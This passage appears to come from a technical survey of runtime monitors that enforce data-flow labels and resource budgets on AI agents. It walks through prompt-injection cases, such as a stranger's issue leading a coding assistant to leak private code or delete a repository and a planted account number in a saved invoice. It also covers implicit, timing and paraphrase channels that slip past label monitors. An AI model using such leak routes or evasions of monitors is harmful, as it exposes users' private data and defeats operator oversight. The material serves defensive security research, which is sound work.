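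The scheme also depends on servers publishing the file. Google's Gmail server, which prompted the work, does not publish it, so in Metere's deployment the operator decided to admit the server and the agent can use only a fixed list of its tools. A signed clearance shows that somebody vouched for the server, but not what the server does with the data.

MCP has no standard format for data labels. Microsoft's prototype puts them in a metadata field that the protocol already provides. GitHub's server can now fill in this field for its results, and Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a standard.

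### One model, many servers

The monitor needs a label for each tool-call argument it checks, but the model writes that argument, and any part of the context may have influenced it. Costa and colleagues therefore give each model output the join of all the labels in the context.

Denning describes an older version of this rule, for systems that gave each running program a label p. The program could read only from places whose labels could flow to p, and write only to places whose labels p could flow to. Every flow through the program was therefore permitted, whatever happened inside it. An agent's context label serves as p, but becomes stricter as the agent reads. The rule doesn't depend on how the model works, so it remains safe when an attacker controls the model's behaviour.

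The drawback is that one private document restricts everything the model writes afterwards. FIDES and CaMeL, two agents built around information-flow control, avoid some of this restriction by keeping tool results out of the main model's context. Costa and colleagues also mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response doesn't draw directly on the omitted messages, but the choice of which messages to omit may still depend on them.

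MCPShield's context isolation property is an attempt to keep servers apart inside one agent. For any two different servers sᵢ and sⱼ, it requires

K^sᵢ(a) ∩ input(call(t_sⱼ)) = ∅,

unless a policy explicitly permits the transfer. K^sᵢ(a) is what agent a knows from server sᵢ, and the other set is the input to a call on server sⱼ. Acharya and Gupta describe the property as preventing knowledge from one server from influencing the agent's behaviour toward another.

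The formula is weaker than that description. An intersection contains only the items that occur in both sets. If the model paraphrases a private document in a web search, the two sets may share no items. If the document leads the model not to make a call, there is no input to compare.

The stronger property, no influence at all, cannot be established when one model reads every server's output and keeps making calls. Acharya and Gupta concede that fine-grained tracking through a model is intractable, although one layer of MCPShield, which nobody has implemented, is supposed to do it. Isolation can hold if the host gives each server a separate context, but an agent copying an invoice from an email server to an accounting server then needs an authorised transfer that preserves the invoice's label.

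The label also has to persist after a conversation ends. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number on Monday. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. Even if the model ignores every planted instruction and makes the right sequence of calls, the money goes to the attacker. SPA stores the label with the invoice, so the account number is still marked untrusted on Tuesday and the monitor can block a payment that uses it.

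### Two policies and an email

Most systems of this kind enforce one or both of two policies. In Costa and colleagues' version, the trusted-action policy lets a consequential call run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The permitted-readers policy lets a call send data only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data.

Microsoft illustrates the permitted-readers policy with an office example. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and its readers are {Alex, Priya}. Another comes from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. Its readers are {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the readers

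{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not in the set, so the agent may not send him a reply on its own. No attack is involved, so a filter that searches for malicious instructions would find none. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

The same calculation blocks a reply telling Marco only that the figures are not ready. It also blocks a thank-you note to Priya, because she is not allowed to read Marco's message. If the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's email, the calculation would have allowed the reply.

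In *APPA*, a design for a monitor that offers an agent ways to recover from a blocked call, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove that no further reads can unblock a call that was blocked because of its recipients or a lack of trust. A read can only leave the label unchanged or tighten it by removing readers or lowering trust. This tightening, called label creep, can happen at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, where |U| is the number of possible readers and |T| is the number of trust levels. For Alex, Priya and Marco with two levels of trust, the limit is four, after which the agent can send nothing to anyone.

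The two policies fail in different cases. Suppose Alex's coding assistant tries to post a public comment, and the operator counts a comment as consequential. The last column of the table shows a rule that blocks the comment only when both policies would.

| What the assistant has read | Trusted-action policy | Permitted-readers policy | Blocked only if both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's issue | blocks | allows | allows |
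| The private code | allows | blocks | allows |
| Both | blocks | blocks | blocks |

Enforcing both policies gives the strongest protection, but then the assistant cannot answer a public question in public. The permitted-readers policy alone would allow the answer, but it would also let an injected instruction delete a repository, since deletion sends nothing to an unauthorised reader. The rule in the last column, which Microsoft uses for the GitHub attack, comes from research on declassification.

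### Releasing data on purpose

Useful systems release some private information by design. A login page reveals whether a password was right, and Alex may want the assistant to publish release notes based on private code. MCPShield's formula allows such releases when they are "explicitly authorised", but does not specify what should count as authorisation when an attacker's text is in the context.

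Robust declassification, a property that Zdancewic and Myers introduced in 2001, addresses the attacker's part in the decision. As Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it, an attacker should be unable to affect either whether the system releases information or what it releases. Their example is a program of one line:

if x then y := declassify(z)

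Here z is secret and everyone can read y. An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens. An attacker who can copy a different secret into z controls what the program releases. If the attacker can change neither x nor z, the release is robust, and an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches it. An auditor then only has to examine what the program releases when nobody attacks it.

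In the attack on Alex's repository, the stranger's issue determines both whether the assistant publishes code and which code it publishes, so the release is not robust. If Alex asks for release notes and the assistant has read only the private code, no stranger has influenced the release of information. Microsoft's policy for chat messages follows this reasoning. If the context is trusted, a message can go to people who aren't among the data's permitted readers. Otherwise, the system asks the user.

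Costa and colleagues observe that releases in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional". That assumption is much less reasonable for a language model, which can paste private code into a progress note by mistake, than for a program whose author wrote the word "declassify". In the email case, if the host labels mail from colleagues as trusted, the robust rule allows the agent to send Marco the sales figures. Robustness protects against attackers, so an operator who also worries about the model's errors needs the permitted-readers policy or a person's approval.

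Robustness can also be too strict. A stranger might ask which version fixed a bug, when the answer is in a private change log. Robustness forbids any answer, because the stranger's question would influence what is released. Myers and colleagues add endorsement, an explicit decision to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted. They also define qualified robustness, a weaker property that allows untrusted data to have a limited effect on releases.

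In APPA, an approval applies to one exact call and leaves the data's label unchanged. If Alex approves an email to Marco, the agent needs a new approval to send the same figures to someone else. Each approver (a person, a fixed rule or another model) also has a preset limit on what it may approve. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a model under an attacker's control cannot get a call with improper recipients past those limits, but an approver can still make a bad decision within them.

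### Tools that read and send in one call

A monitor that looks up the current context label before each call misses leaks through tools that fetch private data and send them out in a single step, because the data don't enter the context before they leave. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool called `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential financial record and emails it to an outside lawyer.

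They prove with a small example that the monitor has to use the label the context will have after the call. The example has two possible readers, "internal" and "external":

1. Before the call, the context contains nothing private, so its readers are {internal, external}.
2. The tool's declaration says that it reads data whose only reader is internal, and the call would send those data to external.
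3. A monitor that uses the label before the call checks {external} ⊆ {internal, external}. This is true, so the call runs and the data leak.
4. A monitor that uses the label after the call first computes {internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal}. It then checks {external} ⊆ {internal}, which is false, and blocks the call before the tool reads or sends anything.

The argument depends on the declaration in step 2 being accurate. APPA checks the tool's result when it comes back and can keep it out of the context, but it cannot recall an email the tool has already sent. No short declaration would be accurate for a shell command.

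Many tools have no declaration. APPA marks their results as unknown and lets the agent continue until a call requires a definite label. An operator-approved function must then supply one, and if none can, the monitor blocks the call. Operators can therefore add declarations gradually, but this is as safe as complete labelling only if the function never supplies a label less restrictive than the correct one.

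To limit label creep, the agent can read a risky document in a temporary branch. The branch starts with a copy of the main context and its label. It keeps the document's full text and returns only a value in a form fixed beforehand, such as one of four severity levels for a bug. A choice among four levels carries at most two bits, so a stranger who wrote the document has little room to pass an instruction to the main context, but can still make the branch return the wrong level. The operator decides whether the main context may treat the answer as trusted.

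Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 office workflows with three models, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 176 of 200 runs (88 percent), but without branches that share fell to 56.5 percent. They designed the workflows to exercise APPA's own mechanisms, so the drop shows that branches matter for such tasks but is a weaker guide to how an agent would do on others.

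### Noninterference

Systems can use labels to control secrets, and noninterference defines what it would mean for that control to succeed. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part sees later.

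For a secret s and public input x, let out(x, s) be everything an outsider can observe during a run. Noninterference requires

out(x, s₀) = out(x, s₁) for every x and every pair of secrets s₀ and s₁.

Language models usually choose their words at random from a distribution, so two runs can differ even when the secret stays the same. The probabilistic form therefore compares how likely each output is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, a system that checks each tool call just before it runs, express it in essence as

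d(egress(x, s₀), egress(x, s₁)) ≤ δ for every x, s₀ and s₁.

Here egress(x, s) is the probability distribution over the full sequence of messages and other data that leave the agent, d is a distance between distributions, and δ is the largest distance the policy allows. Suppose an agent publishes "yes" with probability 0.9 under one secret and 0.2 under another, and otherwise publishes "no". The total variation distance, the usual choice for d, is then 0.7.

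The definition does not need to list the forms a leak can take, because a secret still changes the distribution when the model translates it, encodes it or spreads it over several messages. But no finite number of test runs can establish the property for every context an attacker might supply. Li and colleagues call the definition a "yardstick" and do not claim that PACE meets it for any value of δ.

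### Explicit, implicit and timing flows

An explicit flow copies information from one place to another, as when an agent pastes private code into a comment. An implicit flow passes information through the choice of what to do. Denning's example is the statement

if a = 0 then b := 0,

run when b is not zero. Afterwards, anyone who can read b knows whether a was zero. If a was not zero, the program never assigned anything to b, yet b still reveals that fact.

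An agent can leak private data through its choice of tool calls. Suppose Alex's assistant reads the private login code, then opens one public web page if the code has a flaw and another if it doesn't. Neither address contains any of the code, but the operator of the pages learns whether there is a flaw. A monitor that checks only what the agent sends, and treats opening a page as harmless reading, will miss this leak.

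Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It requires that, for any given sequence of operations, the effects an outsider sees are the same whatever the secrets are. The outsider may still infer something about the secrets from which sequence took place. They consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect ban every publicly visible call after an agent has read anything private.

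SPA covers more of the implicit flows. Before any tool runs, the model writes a complete plan in a small language that makes every condition visible. Each step that depends on a condition also receives that condition's label. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, which Denning describes, used the same idea in the 1970s. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, turning on SPA's label checks reduced the share of tasks completed when no attack was present from 53 to 29 percent. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to integrity checks, which rejected plans that used tool results in sensitive actions, so it does not show how much tracking conditions reduces task completion.

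Timing flows are even harder to control. If an agent takes longer to process a longer private file, a server that receives its next call can learn something about the file from the delay, even if the call's contents are always the same. Denning leaves out comparable channels, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared computer. Costa et al. and Kravchenko et al. exclude timing from their guarantees.

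Blocking a call can also reveal information. If an assistant normally comments on every issue and the monitor blocks its comments whenever private data are in the context, a missing comment suggests that the assistant has read private data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that visible refusals can still leak information in PACE.

### What PACE guarantees

PACE keeps a graph of the data an agent has read, the calls it has made and their effects. When the agent proposes an unsafe call, PACE searches the graph for paths from protected or untrusted data to that call. It has to break every such path by changing or blocking the proposed call, because it cannot undo earlier calls. A separate check compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised.

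Li and colleagues prove that a real chain of influence from protected data to an unsafe effect cannot complete at the call if three main conditions hold: the graph contains every link in the chain before the call runs, the labels on its sources and effects are complete, and the chosen change actually breaks the link. Text the model has reworded often has no recorded link to its source, so a paraphrased secret can fall outside PACE's guarantee even though it counts as a leak under probabilistic noninterference.

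Breaking every recorded path also stops most useful work. In a test on part of AgentDojo with a Qwen model, the path check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4 percent to zero, but task completion fell from 76.8 to 13.6 percent. The full system also prevented all attacks from succeeding, and it completed 67.2 percent of tasks. It completed more tasks partly by restoring calls that the path check had blocked but the authority check had approved. The proof about broken paths does not cover those calls.

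Li and colleagues also ask whether a careful review beforehand could make some of these checks unnecessary. Their example is an add-on whose code always calls `send_email(body)`, with written instructions for how the model should compose the body. One version of the instructions uses a fixed template, while another tells the model to copy a password from its context. The code and interface are identical in both versions, so a review based only on them can't remove the check for the safe version without also removing it for the one that leaks the password.

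The theorem applies only where the review cannot tell the versions apart. Better evidence could distinguish them, but a signed clearance of the kind Metere proposes would not, because it describes the server that receives the email, and both versions may use the same server. The email's body does not exist until the model writes it, so the monitor has to check it after that and before the call.

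## Theory of resource limits: budgets, reservations and delegation

A data-flow check examines the contents of a call, which exist before the call runs, but a resource check depends on how much the call uses, which is often unknown until the call is over. This is a difficulty for limits on tokens, money or time, but not for Alex's limit of 20 calls, because every call counts as exactly one.

### What a budget counts

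Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give the general form of a resource limit. Let cᵢ(t) be the amount of resource i that an agent has used by time t, and let bᵢ be its budget for that resource. Then

cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource i, and t − t_start ≤ τ,

where τ is the longest the agent may run. Their example budgets include 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and 5 dollars. Each budget is separate, so an agent that has used few tokens gets no extra calls in return. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime, the software layer inside which agents run, that also counts bytes read and written, processor time and peak memory.

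A limit on the number of calls does not limit total cost, since one call may process a sentence and the next a whole book. Cost per call also tends to rise during a run, because the model rereads its context each time. If every tool result adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens of results after the first tool call and 40,000 after the twentieth, for a total of 420,000 over the run. The recorded count can also be lower than the number of requests made, as in Agent libOS, which treats a model call and its automatic retries as one logical call. Zhang warns that the system's counters do not measure what the provider bills.

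Ye and Tan make the budget one part of a contract between an agent and whoever assigns the work:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | what the agent receives | a repository and the number of a proposed change |
| O, output | the form and minimum quality of the result | a summary, a list of faults and a verdict |
| S, skills | the tools and knowledge the agent may use | data analysis but no payments |
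| R, resources | the budgets bᵢ | 50 calls |
| T, time | the start and the duration τ | 90 seconds |
| Φ, success | weighted conditions whose total must reach a threshold | all items processed |
| Ψ, termination | events that end the contract regardless of success | a budget runs out, or the user cancels |

A contract starts as a draft, becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. The inequality lets an agent use all of its budget, but the contract counts as violated once cᵢ ≥ bᵢ. An agent that makes the last of its 50 allowed calls without having finished has therefore stayed within its budget but violated its contract, so an implementation has to choose one of the two rules.

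### Why the check has to come first

Ye and Tan's monitor adds up an agent's consumption after each action and stops the agent once it has used up a budget. A model provider reports a call's total tokens only when the call is over, so the monitor cannot stop a single large call partway through. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

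If no single call can use more than m, checking the total after each call keeps it below b + m, where b is the budget. A monitor given m can keep the total within b by refusing any call when the amount already used plus m exceeds b. Before a call runs, a sound limit therefore sets aside the most that the call could use.

For a model call, that cost is the price of the input plus the price of the longest output the provider will allow. *MeterRouter* (2026), a system that assigns a model to each step of a multi-agent task, uses the money left to set a cap on the output. Suppose 10 cents remain, the input costs at most 3 cents, and output costs 15 dollars per million tokens. The other 7 cents pay for 4,666 tokens, so MeterRouter caps the output there. If the money left would not pay for even a minimal answer from any model, MeterRouter ends the step without making a call.

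The calculation is reliable only if its upper bounds are correct. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) finds that providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output cap does not limit, and therefore excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series from the guarantee. For those models, the reservation is a backup to the provider's own controls.

Safe estimates also tie up money that calls don't spend. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens brought the ratio close to one, but added one to two seconds to each call. If an agent makes one call at a time, the excess matters mostly near the end of the budget, because the system releases it after each call. With ten calls running in parallel, the system holds the excess for all ten at once. Even a single call can be refused if its reservation is too large. In an experiment in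 *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), the system refused a task because its reservation of about 4 cents exceeded an initial allowance of 2.5 cents.

### From quote to release

A reservation system handles each call in five steps:

1. **Quote.** Work out the most the call could cost.
2. **Reserve.** Check that this amount fits, and set it aside.
3. **Dispatch.** Send the call.
4. **Settle.** Replace the reserved amount with the actual cost.
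5. **Release.** Return the difference to the budget.

Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, a runtime that records and limits agents' actions, write the check in step 2 as

B + Σⱼ eⱼ + e_new ≤ L.

B is the cost of all settled calls, the sum is the total reserved for calls still running, e_new is the quote for the new call, and L is the limit. With a limit of $5.00, $3.20 settled and $1.00 reserved, a call quoted at $0.60 may run because the total would be $4.80. A call quoted at $0.90 has to wait, even if it would probably cost only $0.10.

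They prove that settled spending never exceeds L if three conditions hold: reservations and settlements behave as though they happened one at a time, every call keeps its reservation until it settles, and every quote equals the actual cost. The proof tracks the total B + Σⱼ eⱼ. A new reservation cannot raise this total above L, and settling a call leaves it unchanged because the call's reservation is removed and an equal cost is added to B. The limit also holds if quotes are upper bounds, since settling a call then lowers the total or leaves it the same. If some quotes are too low, spending exceeds L by at most the sum of the shortfalls.

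Systems differ on whether a failed call counts against the limit. Pollard releases the whole reservation. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' authorization rules, keeps the charge against the quota. Pollard's choice is fair if a failed call consumes nothing, but it lets an agent repeat a failing call indefinitely unless another limit applies. Agenra's rule seems better for a cap meant to stop runaway loops.

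### Ten calls and two sub-agents

The condition that reservations happen one at a time may sound like a technicality. Suppose ten calls remain and an agent has two sub-agents running at once, each of which needs eight:

1. Sub-agent A reads the counter and finds 10.
2. Sub-agent B reads the counter and finds 10.
3. A confirms that 8 ≤ 10 and makes eight calls.
4. B confirms that 8 ≤ 10 and makes eight calls.

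Together the two agents make 16 calls. If each then writes 10 − 8 = 2 to the counter, its final value is 2, which does not show that they exceeded their budget.

An atomic reservation prevents this by checking the budget and setting aside the amount in one indivisible step, so no other request can come in between. Once A has reserved eight calls, a request from B for eight fails because 8 + 8 = 16 exceeds the budget of 10. B can request two instead, or wait for A to return the calls it does not use.

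In Khan's experiment, concurrent sub-agents without this protection overspent in all 30 runs. A lock around the counter prevented overspending in all 30, as did a programming-language feature that stops code from copying a budget. Syed and Silaghi tested Pollard with competing processes on one machine, and none of 122 groups broke a limit when Pollard's conditions held. They also tested three weaker designs, each of which overspent by 280 units in total: checking after the call, giving each process its own lock, and counting only settled calls.

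Pollard's reservations expire, because a worker that crashes would otherwise hold its reserved capacity forever. In two tests, the researchers paused a worker until its reservation expired. Other workers used the freed capacity, and when the paused worker then finished its call, the total went over the limit.

Budgets are harder to enforce when agents cannot reach the shared counter. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, consider two agents that lose contact while one unit of budget remains unassigned. If each must be able to spend the unit without asking anyone, both may spend it, since neither can tell whether the other already has. Assigning the unit to one agent beforehand prevents this, but the other agent then cannot spend it.

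### When nobody knows whether a call ran

When an agent sends a payment and receives no reply, it cannot tell whether the request never arrived or the payment went through and the reply was lost. Zhang designed Agent libOS to account for this uncertainty.

Before a call leaves, the runtime stores a record of what it is about to do and, for calls with a resource limit, reserves the maximum usage in the same database transaction. A cheaper preliminary check can reject calls that obviously do not fit, but it holds nothing, so two calls could both pass it. The runtime checks permissions again and sends the call. What it learns afterwards determines the charge:

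| What the runtime knows | What it does with the reservation |
|---|---|
| The call never started | releases all of it |
| The call ended and its usage is known | charges the actual usage and releases the rest |
| The call may have run and its usage is unknown | charges the maximum |

A timeout or crash is not evidence that the call never started. After a crash, the runtime does not resend a call whose outcome is uncertain. It may ask the provider for a receipt if the provider's integration supports this; otherwise the outcome stays unknown. If accounting fails after an email has gone out, the email remains sent, and the reservation stays open for the recovery process to handle.

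Charging the reserved maximum when a request's cost is unconfirmed can add a lot to the recorded total. The runner in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* made 221 requests under a similar rule. The 215 with confirmed costs came to 12.1 cents, and charging the other six at their reserved maximum raised the recorded bound to 36.3 cents. Those six were under 3 percent of the requests but account for two-thirds of the bound.

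Refunding a worker's units when it appears to have failed would waste less of the budget, but it is unsafe. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinator has a limit of two payments and allocates one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply is lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives A's unit to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment completes, bringing the total to three. A longer timeout would not help, because the coordinator cannot distinguish a delayed reply from a request that never ran.

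Their remedy is a ledger in which every unit is always in exactly one place:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

A unit in transit is being transferred to another agent. A quarantined unit belongs to a call that may have run, and a forfeited unit belongs to a call whose outcome the operator has stopped trying to determine. In the example, B's payment is committed and A's is quarantined, so B has nothing left to spend. The guarantee about real payments holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the maximum charge, so it does not cover an agent that has its own card number.

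A retry can also exceed a limit of one action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has approved one transfer of $500. The agent receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent asks again and receives a new token, which lets it send another $500 without using either token twice.

Xu and colleagues attach the budget to the user's approval instead of the token. Every retry then carries the same key, and a bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result without paying again. If the bank ignores the key, the system can still limit how many payments it approves, but not how many take place. However, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may respond to a timeout with a new plan that splits the payment or uses a different tool, so the second attempt no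 longer matches the first.

### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent can give two helpers the same permission without either having more authority than the agent had. But if an agent with a budget of ten calls gives each helper a budget of ten, together they can make 20. The subset rule for delegated permissions is therefore too weak for budgets, because the helpers' budgets must total no more than the agent's.

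Ye and Tan require the budgets of an agent's children to sum to no more than the agent's own:

Σ R_child ≤ R_parent.

Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, also count what the parent uses itself. For an agent A,

c_A + Σ B_child ≤ B_A,

where c_A is A's own consumption. It follows that the whole tree of agents stays within the budget at its root. An agent without children stays within its own budget. If every child's subtree stays within the child's budget, then the parent's subtree uses at most c_A + Σ B_child, which is no more than B_A. Repeating the step up the tree reaches the root.

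A program can check the allocation before any model runs. In the paper's example, an orchestrator with 30 rounds and 100 calls gives its three helpers budgets that add up to exactly 30 rounds and 100 calls. This satisfies Ye and Tan's rule, but under the stricter rule the orchestrator cannot make any calls itself. The proof also assumes that each tool call has a fixed cost. If costs vary at random, Talluri and colleagues obtain a limit only on expected consumption.

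Elapsed time does not divide among helpers in the same way. Two helpers that run in parallel for 100 seconds use 200 seconds of computing time, but only 100 seconds pass. Adding their times is safe but stricter than a deadline requires, which is a good reason to keep the limit on duration separate.

A fixed division also leaves capacity idle when one helper finishes early. Ye and Tan hold back a reserve of 10 to 15 percent and return each finished agent's unused budget to a shared pool. Agent libOS charges every call to the agent that made it and to all of its ancestors, so an ancestor's limit covers everything below it. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data an agent may obtain, similarly keeps one ledger for a whole family of tasks. A second family approved for the same person gets its own ledger, so an agent that could start new families freely would have no overall limit,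 but FactGate requires a person to approve each one.

Ye and Tan tested delegation with a researcher, an analyst and a report writer working on 50 topics under a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. They report no violations of the conservation rule, meaning that the budgets the agents received never added up to more than the total. In the same experiment, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, and its overrun of 16,000 is larger than a 15 percent reserve would have been. The conservation rule limits actual token use only if each agent stays within its own budget, and a monitor that checks after each call cannot ensure that.

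The variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower with contracts than without, but one disastrous run without a contract explains most of the difference. Excluding that run reduces the factor to 1.4.

### A cap is no promise to finish

A monitor can enforce a cap by itself, because it only has to refuse the next call. It cannot ensure that the task finishes within the cap, since that depends on which calls the model chooses and what those calls return.

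Ye and Tan's other three experiments show both the savings and the possible drawbacks of caps. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it. Half the runs had a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and the other half had no token budget and up to six rounds. Average use was 3,461 tokens with the limits and 34,606 without. The agents solved 37 problems with the limits and 42 without, a difference that is not statistically significant, though 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The average run with limits used far fewer than 50,000 tokens, so the token cap can explain little of the saving. The lower limit on rounds and the prompts that told the agents how much they had left are more likely causes.

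In another experiment, a model attempted 50 logic puzzles under three settings. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 70 percent and ran out of time on 26 percent. It solved 76 percent with 60 seconds and a little reasoning, and 86 percent with 90 seconds and more reasoning. In the last experiment, agents drafted messages for 24 crises. Those with limits and a quality threshold used 23 percent fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, so a cap on rounds can sometimes help a task finish.

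A guarantee of finishing needs assumptions about the task. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, prove one for an agent that explores several lines of reasoning and scores each step. They assume that some line exists on which every step raises the score by at least a fixed amount, so that K steps are enough, and that the agent picks the next step on that line with probability at least p each time. The agent then reaches the required score with probability at least 1 − ε if its budget covers

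(K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε)) / p

steps at their maximum cost. For K = 5, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 165 steps for a solution that needs five. Reaching the score means only that the model rates its evidence as sufficient, so the answer may still be wrong. And if a search tool returns nothing useful, the assumption of steady progress fails.

A more modest aim is for the agent to stop in an orderly way when it reaches its limit. MeterRouter sets aside the minimum budget that later steps need before it decides how much the current step may use, so that some remains for a final answer. An agent that books a flight and a hotel would likewise need to set aside enough for the second booking before making the first, because a cap that takes effect between them would leave the user with only one.

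Attackers can also stop an agent's work by exhausting its caps. If a stranger's issue persuades Alex's assistant to reread every public issue, the limit of 20 calls ends the loop, but the genuine issues go unanswered. A hostile tool server could accept calls and never reply, and a host that deducts the maximum for every unknown outcome would use up its budget without getting any results. Cost-inflation attacks, which provoke an agent into expensive work, can also end a task by using up its money.

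Smaller budgets within the main one limit the damage. Alex could allow three calls for each issue, so that one hostile issue wastes at most three. But a stranger who files seven hostile issues can still use up all 20 calls.

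## What a monitor can guarantee, and what has been proved by machine

A monitor can easily enforce Alex's limit of 20 calls by refusing the twenty-first. Some security requirements have no definite moment when refusing a step would keep the run within the rule. Schneider worked out which requirements have such a moment, for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break the policy.

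### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider defines a security policy as any condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce, so a policy may compare one run with another. A stopping monitor sees a single run, and only the part that has already happened. It can therefore enforce a policy only if

1. the policy judges each run by itself;
2. a partial run that is unacceptable stays unacceptable however it continues;
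3. every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after finitely many steps.

The condition on continuations holds because a program may end at any point. If a partial run is unacceptable, the monitor has to prevent it, which also rules out every longer run that begins the same way, even those that would have ended well.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading files. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the "file read" state it stops the program if it tries to send a message.

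| Requirement | Does one partial run settle it? | What a stopping monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The run makes at most 20 calls | yes | enforce it exactly |
| Every recorded author of the context may perform the call | yes, if the monitor has the authors and permissions | enforce it exactly |
| Everyone who can see the destination may read all the data in the context | yes, if the data carry labels | enforce it exactly |
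| A secret makes no difference to what outsiders see | no, this compares runs | enforce a different rule, usually a stricter one |
| The task eventually finishes | no, a later call may finish it | nothing |

The privilege requirement in the table refers to recorded authors because actual influence can't be determined from a single run. Whether the stranger's issue changed a call depends on what the model would have done without it.

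A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it has to be able to prevent the bad step as well as recognise it. For example, a rule that nobody waits more than a minute for a shared resource is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because time passes anyway.

Safety properties can be combined, because two stopping monitors in a row enforce both of their policies. An operator can therefore run privilege, data-flow and budget checks as separate components. Stopping more runs than necessary never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy all the rules in the first three rows, but it would be useless.

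### Holding calls back

Suppose Alex wants a travel agent to book both a flight and a hotel, or neither. A run with only the flight booked is unacceptable, but booking a hotel would fix it. A monitor that can only stop the run would have to block the flight booking, which would also block every complete trip in which the flight is booked first.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that edit automata can enforce some policies of this kind. These are more capable monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. Such a monitor can hold back the flight booking until the agent asks for the hotel, and then make both bookings. Its output must always obey the policy, and a run that already obeyed the policy must come out unchanged or equivalent.

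By those standards, edit automata can enforce any reasonable "infinite renewal" property. A run that goes on forever satisfies such a property exactly when it is acceptable at infinitely many points. For example, an agent that books trips forever satisfies the trip rule because the run is acceptable again after each hotel, but an agent that books one last flight and then does other things forever violates it. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property and some requirements that something good eventually happens.

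The model comes from *Edit Automata*, an earlier paper by the same researchers. That paper also defines weaker monitors that can suppress or insert actions, but not both. Acharya and Gupta adopt the model for MCPShield's runtime layer, which would suppress calls above a rate limit and insert a request for the user's confirmation before a risky call.

Holding calls back works less well for an agent than for an ordinary program, because the model usually needs the result of one call to choose the next. While the monitor is withholding the flight booking, the monitor has no confirmation to return, and the agent may give up or try another airline. The hotel may also refuse the hotel booking when the monitor sends it, whereas in the theory every action the monitor releases happens.

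### Why secrecy takes two runs

Even an edit automaton monitors one run at a time, but noninterference is defined by comparing runs. Suppose a system holds a secret bit and publishes another bit, and all four combinations can occur, so the published bit reveals nothing about the secret. If a monitor stops the two runs in which the bits differ, the published bit always equals the secret. Stopping runs can therefore create a leak, which could not happen if secrecy were a safety property.

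Michael Clarkson and Schneider later introduced the term hyperproperty for a condition on sets of runs. For a deterministic system, one pair of runs can disprove noninterference. A tester can look for such a pair by running an agent twice, but a monitor in daily use can observe only the current run.

Monitors enforce a label rule instead, because each run satisfies or breaks it independently of other runs. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stronger policy, which implies the absence of such flow but is not equivalent to it. The label rule therefore also blocks harmless calls, such as a comment that only thanks a stranger for a bug report. For agents, following the label rule still doesn't prevent every information flow. The label checks in FIDES cover the contents of calls, but not what an outsider can infer from which calls take place or how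 long they take.

### Predicting who could gain a permission

A monitor only has to check whether the current permissions allow the current call. An operator may also want to know whether any sequence of permitted changes could eventually give a stranger write access to Alex's private repository. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no program can answer this kind of question for every system.

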